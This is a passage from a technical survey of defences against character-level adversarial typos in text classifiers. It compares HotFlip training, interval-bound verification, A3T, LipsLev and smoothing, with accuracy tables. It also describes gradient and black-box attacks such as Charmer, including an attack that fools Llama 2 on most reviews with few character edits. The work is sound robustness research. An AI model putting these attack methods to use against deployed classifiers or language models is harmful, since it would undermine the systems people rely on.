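On film reviews with up to three typos, the resulting classifier had a clean accuracy of 74.2% and an exhaustive accuracy of 73.1%, compared with 79.0% and 25.8% after HotFlip training. It classified about 1,330 of the 1,821 test reviews correctly whatever permitted typos were made, up from 470, but made about 90 more errors on clean reviews. Its accuracy under the HotFlip attack was also 73.1%, so here the gradient attack no longer missed anything.

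The gain was smaller where HotFlip training had already worked well. On news with two typos, training with the bound gave 87.1% exhaustive accuracy and 87.6% clean accuracy, compared with 81.6% and 90.5% after HotFlip training. On word-level models with synonym replacements, it raised exhaustive accuracy by only two points and lowered clean accuracy by three.

Verification takes little computation. The simplex has at most 206 corners for a review, counting the original, and at most 722 for a news item. The corners go through the first layer, and propagating the intervals from there takes about two forward passes. A larger budget enlarges the simplex without adding corners, so Huang and colleagues could verify reviews against six typos.

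The small number of corners depends on the keyboard rule. The method also assumes that the text keeps its length, so it doesn't cover insertions or deletions. The networks had one convolutional layer followed by one or a few dense layers. Huang and colleagues expect the bounds to loosen with depth and leave recurrent and attention-based networks to later work.

### Searching some edits and bounding others

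*Robustness to Programmable String Transformations via Augmented Abstract Training* (2020) combines search and proofs in a method called A3T. The person training the model lists the permitted edits and how many of each are allowed, such as two swaps and two keyboard typos. Within these limits, the news headline "ky. company wins grant to study peptides" can become "yk. company wins granf to st8dy peptides", which changed its predicted category from Sci/Tech to World.

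A3T searches for the worst swaps, deletions or insertions, then builds a simplex of keyboard typos around each text it finds. The model trains on the largest loss bound from these simplexes. This value can be below the true worst loss because the search may miss a harmful deletion, or above it because the bound overestimates the loss from typos.

One version of A3T uses HotFlip for the search, and the other tries all the searched edits. In the film-review experiments, the attacker could make one keyboard typo and one edit of another type. Each cell gives clean accuracy first and exhaustive accuracy second:

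| Training | Typo and swap | Typo and deletion | Typo and insertion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77.0 / 23.0 | 77.0 / 25.8 | 77.0 / 24.4 |
| HotFlip | 71.4 / 34.8 | 76.6 / 38.0 | 76.1 / 33.4 |
| A3T with HotFlip search | 73.6 / 35.2 | 75.3 / 32.9 | 72.4 / 44.7 |
| A3T with full search | 70.2 / 38.7 | 72.5 / 44.8 | 71.6 / 55.2 |

(For swaps with full search, the paper prints 48.7, but its stated gain of 15.7 points over ordinary training implies 38.7, as do its averages.)

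Full search gave the highest exhaustive accuracy and the lowest clean accuracy in all three settings. For deletions, A3T with HotFlip search did worse than plain HotFlip training, so adding a bound doesn't always make up for a weak search. On news, where the attacker could edit only the first 30 to 35 characters, full search reached 86.2% to 86.8%, two to four points more than HotFlip training, and its clean accuracy was also slightly higher.

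Swaps don't change the length of a text, so the simplex method can cover them without any search. On news, the method worked about as well as A3T. On reviews, clean accuracy fell to 58.8%, hardly better than always predicting the more common label. A bound that is too loose makes the network less confident on texts it could have classified correctly.

Full search is feasible only when the set of edits to search is small. A 300-character text has more than 20 billion variants with up to four deletions and one typo. A3T also requires a first layer that is linear or convolutional, so it doesn't cover recurrent networks. The trainer has to decide by hand which edits to search and which to bound.

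### Limiting how much one edit can change the output

Another kind of proof uses the classifier's lead, the score of the correct label minus the score of a rival. If one edit can change the lead by at most $G$, then $k$ edits can change it by at most $kG$. A text with a lead of 2.5 and $G = 1$ is therefore safe against any two edits. In 2025, Abad Rocamora and colleagues used this idea to build LipsLev, a method that covers every insertion, deletion and replacement.

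The number $G$ is a Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast a function's output can change as its input changes. LipsLev computes one constant per layer and multiplies them:

$$G = \lVert w_y - w_{\hat{y}}\rVert \cdot \prod_j M(K^{(j)}) \cdot M(E)$$

$M(E)$ is the constant for the embedding layer. Inserting or deleting a letter adds or removes one embedding, and replacing a letter changes one embedding to another. $M(E)$ is the largest distance any of these edits can cause, which is the length of the longest embedding or the largest distance between two embeddings, whichever is greater. $M(K^{(j)})$ is the constant for the $j$-th convolutional layer. As a filter slides over the text, each letter is multiplied once by each column of the filter's weights, so this constant adds up the sizes of the columns. The first factor compares the final weights of the correct label $y$ and the rival $\hat{y}$.

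Inserting a letter shifts the text after it, but this causes no trouble because the classifier sums the filter outputs over all positions. The sum doesn't depend on where each output occurs. HotFlip's vector form represents the same insertion as a long series of flips.

The embeddings in the toy word "tea" were (1, 0) for "a", (0, 1) for "e" and (1, −1) for "t". The largest gap is between "e" and "t", at 2.24, and no embedding is longer than that, so $M(E) = 2.24$. Suppose the network has one convolutional layer with $M(K) = 0.8$ and the final weights differ by 0.5. Then $G = 2.24 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 \approx 0.89$. If the correct label leads by 2, the proof covers two edits, because 2 divided by 0.89 is about 2.24.

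Ordinary training makes $G$ far too large for proofs. On film reviews, it produced a classifier with 87.2% validation accuracy but a $G$ of 129, which was too large to prove anything. Abad Rocamora and colleagues first tried penalizing a large $G$, but this produced either accurate classifiers with almost no proofs or classifiers that almost always gave the same answer. LipsLev instead divides every layer by its own constant, so $G$ can't exceed 1.

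The table gives results on the first 1,000 test texts, or 50 for fake news, averaged over three training runs. Each row uses the way of measuring vector length that proved the most texts safe against one edit:

| Dataset | Clean accuracy | Proved safe, one edit | Safe when every single edit is tried | Proved safe, two edits | Accuracy under Charmer, two edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 74.80% | 38.80% | 62.07% | 13.93% | 46.47% |
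| Film reviews (SST-2) | 69.69% | 18.69% | 45.22% | 1.83% | 26.11% |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 74.57% | 31.37% | 67.43% | 5.90% | 59.77% |
| Fake news | 98.00% | 91.33% | 92.00% | 75.33% | 79.33% |

On AG News, LipsLev proves safety for about three-fifths of the texts that are really safe against one edit. For two edits, nobody could try every variant, so the true accuracy lies between 13.93% and 46.47%. The range is much narrower on fake news. Those articles are long and their labels seem easy to predict, so the classifier's margin is probably large compared with the effect of one edit.

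A proof takes one forward pass, or about 0.01 seconds for a news item, compared with 29 seconds for trying every edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues also adapted Huang and colleagues' interval method to insertions and deletions. On the same AG News classifier, the adapted method proved 29.10% of the texts safe against one edit and took longer than trying every edit. It couldn't handle two edits, because stretching the simplex no longer covers the texts when their lengths change.

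LipsLev reduces clean accuracy, which fell from 87.2% to 66.6% on the validation reviews when every layer had to stay within its limit. Adding more convolutional layers lowered both clean and verified accuracy.

Randomized smoothing doesn't restrict the network. RS-Del, a 2023 smoothing method, classifies many copies of a text with random characters deleted and combines the answers. The proof applies to the combined classifier and holds only with high probability. Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran RS-Del on their own classifiers, deleting nine in ten characters and sampling 5,000 copies per text. It proved 22.40% of reviews safe against one edit, compared with 14.57% for LipsLev on the same classifier, but clean accuracy dropped from 69.95% to 59.17%. It proved only 4.60% of AG News texts safe. These classifiers had apparently not been trained on texts with most characters deleted, so the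 comparison may be unfair to RS-Del.

### What each method costs and covers

The clean accuracies below are for film reviews, before and after the special training. LipsLev's clean accuracies come from the validation set.

| Training method | Work per training text | Edits covered | Largest model trained | Clean accuracy | Accuracy against hostile edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotFlip, one-shot | One forward and one backward pass | Flips, and other edits with more work | Convolutional and recurrent networks | 79.8% → 79.0% | 25.8% (three keyboard typos, all tried) |
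| Charmer | About 1,300 forward passes per edit | Any single-character edit | BERT, about 110 million parameters | 92.4% → 87.2% | 69.5% (one edit, attack only) |
| Interval bounds | Up to 206 variants through the first layer, then about two passes | Replacements by a keyboard neighbour | One convolutional layer plus dense layers | 79.8% → 74.2% | 73.1% (three keyboard typos, all tried) |
| A3T with full search | One pass per searched variant, then a bound | Keyboard typos plus swaps, deletions or insertions | One convolutional layer plus dense layers | 77.0% → 70.2–72.5% | 38.7–55.2% (one typo and one other edit, all tried) |
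| LipsLev | One forward pass, plus the layer constants | Any single-character edit | Up to four convolutional layers | 87.2% → 66.6% | 14.6% proved, 48.8% with all tried (one edit) |

The last column mixes results against different attackers, so we can't use it to rank the methods. Only the HotFlip and interval bounds rows share the same network and the same edits, and of those two, interval bounds does clearly better. LipsLev's low figure is for an attacker who can put any character anywhere.

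Of the four replacements for HotFlip, only Charmer has been used to train a model with more than a few layers. This is possible because Charmer needs only the model's outputs.

### Word-piece models

In a word-piece model, the gradient cannot pass through the tokeniser to the letters, so HotFlip can score only swaps of whole pieces.

A typo harms such a model in two ways, by changing the letters and by changing how the tokeniser splits them. Steger, Li and colleagues (2026) isolate the second effect in *Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness*. The word "revolution" may be a single piece in the vocabulary, but it can also be split into "re", "v", "ol" and "ution". When Steger and colleagues fed a small Llama model unchanged text with random splits instead of the usual one, its accuracy on questions about the letters inside words fell by 29.8%.

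Fine-tuning on random splits removed most of the damage without lowering accuracy on ordinary splits. One common sampling method favours certain splits and never produces others. Against an attacker who searched for the most harmful split, models trained with this method did markedly worse than models trained on evenly sampled splits. Here, too, training on random changes protected less when it left out some of the changes the attacker could make. The experiments didn't change any letters, so they don't show how much this training helps against typos.

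Attackers with access to the gradient have found several ways around the tokeniser. GBDA and TextGrad follow the gradient over many steps to replace tokens, and CWBA does so while limiting the number of changed characters. In 2024, Abad Rocamora and colleagues ran all three against BERT on AG News:

| Attack | Uses gradients | Success rate | Average character edits | Seconds per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
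| GBDA | yes | 42.09% | 17.76 | 13.86 |
| TextGrad | yes | 85.85% | 55.38 | 7.98 |
| CWBA | yes | 86.72% | 15.71 | 174.15 |
| Charmer, gradient version | yes | 86.94% | 7.33 | 8.15 |
| Charmer | no | 98.51% | 3.68 | 8.74 |

The gradient attacks changed more characters and fooled BERT less often. Token replacements can also alter a text's meaning, and TextGrad reports that 56.5% of its attacks did. Each attack ran with its default settings, so the table does not compare them under a shared budget.

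Abad Rocamora and colleagues point out that, to give proofs for word-piece models, LipsLev would need a limit on how much a one-letter edit can change the tokeniser's output. Transformers, the networks behind BERT and most language models, also have no overall Lipschitz constant, because their output can change arbitrarily fast as the input changes. Removing the tokeniser solves only the first problem, and Transformers that read single characters have done badly on some long classification tasks.

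### Byte-level language models

Language models that read bytes restore the input layer that HotFlip needs. Their main drawback has been the computation needed for training, because text takes several times as many bytes as word pieces, so a byte-level model trains on less text for the same computation. In *Proxy Compression for Language Modeling*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) reduce this computation by giving the model 90% of its training samples in compressed form, for example as word pieces, and only 10% as raw bytes. After training, the model reads and writes only bytes.

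They trained models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on program code, each on 100 billion symbols, and tested how often the models wrote correct programs on their first attempt. On one of the two benchmarks, MBPP-Plus, the results were:

| Input during training | 0.5 billion parameters | 4 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pieces | 29.4% | 46.3% | 48.1% |
| Bytes only | 25.9% | 41.8% | 42.1% |
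| Mostly word pieces, some bytes | 25.4% | 44.4% | 49.5% |

The largest mixed model did slightly better than the word-piece model, and the pure byte-level model did worse than both. For an attacker or a trainer, this means a language model with a slot for every byte no longer has to be weaker than a word-piece model, at least on code and at this scale.

Zheng and colleagues report that their mixed models keep most of the robustness of byte-level models. That robustness comes from the input format. The models are trained only to predict the next symbol, without an inner adversary.

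HotFlip training should fit such a model if the trainer uses only the derivatives for byte values when it picks flips in a byte text. The model's vocabulary has 64 special symbols, 256 byte values and almost 97,000 word pieces, and the backward pass gives a derivative for each of them at every position, but only the 256 byte derivatives correspond to real flips in such a text.

The other methods transfer less easily. LipsLev has no finite constant for attention layers, and interval bounds loosen with every layer. Charmer would work unchanged, but a 300-byte text has 601 slots, so one edit would take 601 + 20 × 257 = 5,741 forward passes of a model with billions of parameters. When Abad Rocamora and colleagues attacked the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, they reduced the number of passes by first finding the ten most important tokens and then trying all characters in a single slot. With up to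 ten edits, this fooled the model on 95.47% of the reviews in about 1.5 seconds each. That is fast enough to attack a test set, but an inner adversary would have to repeat the attack for every training text.
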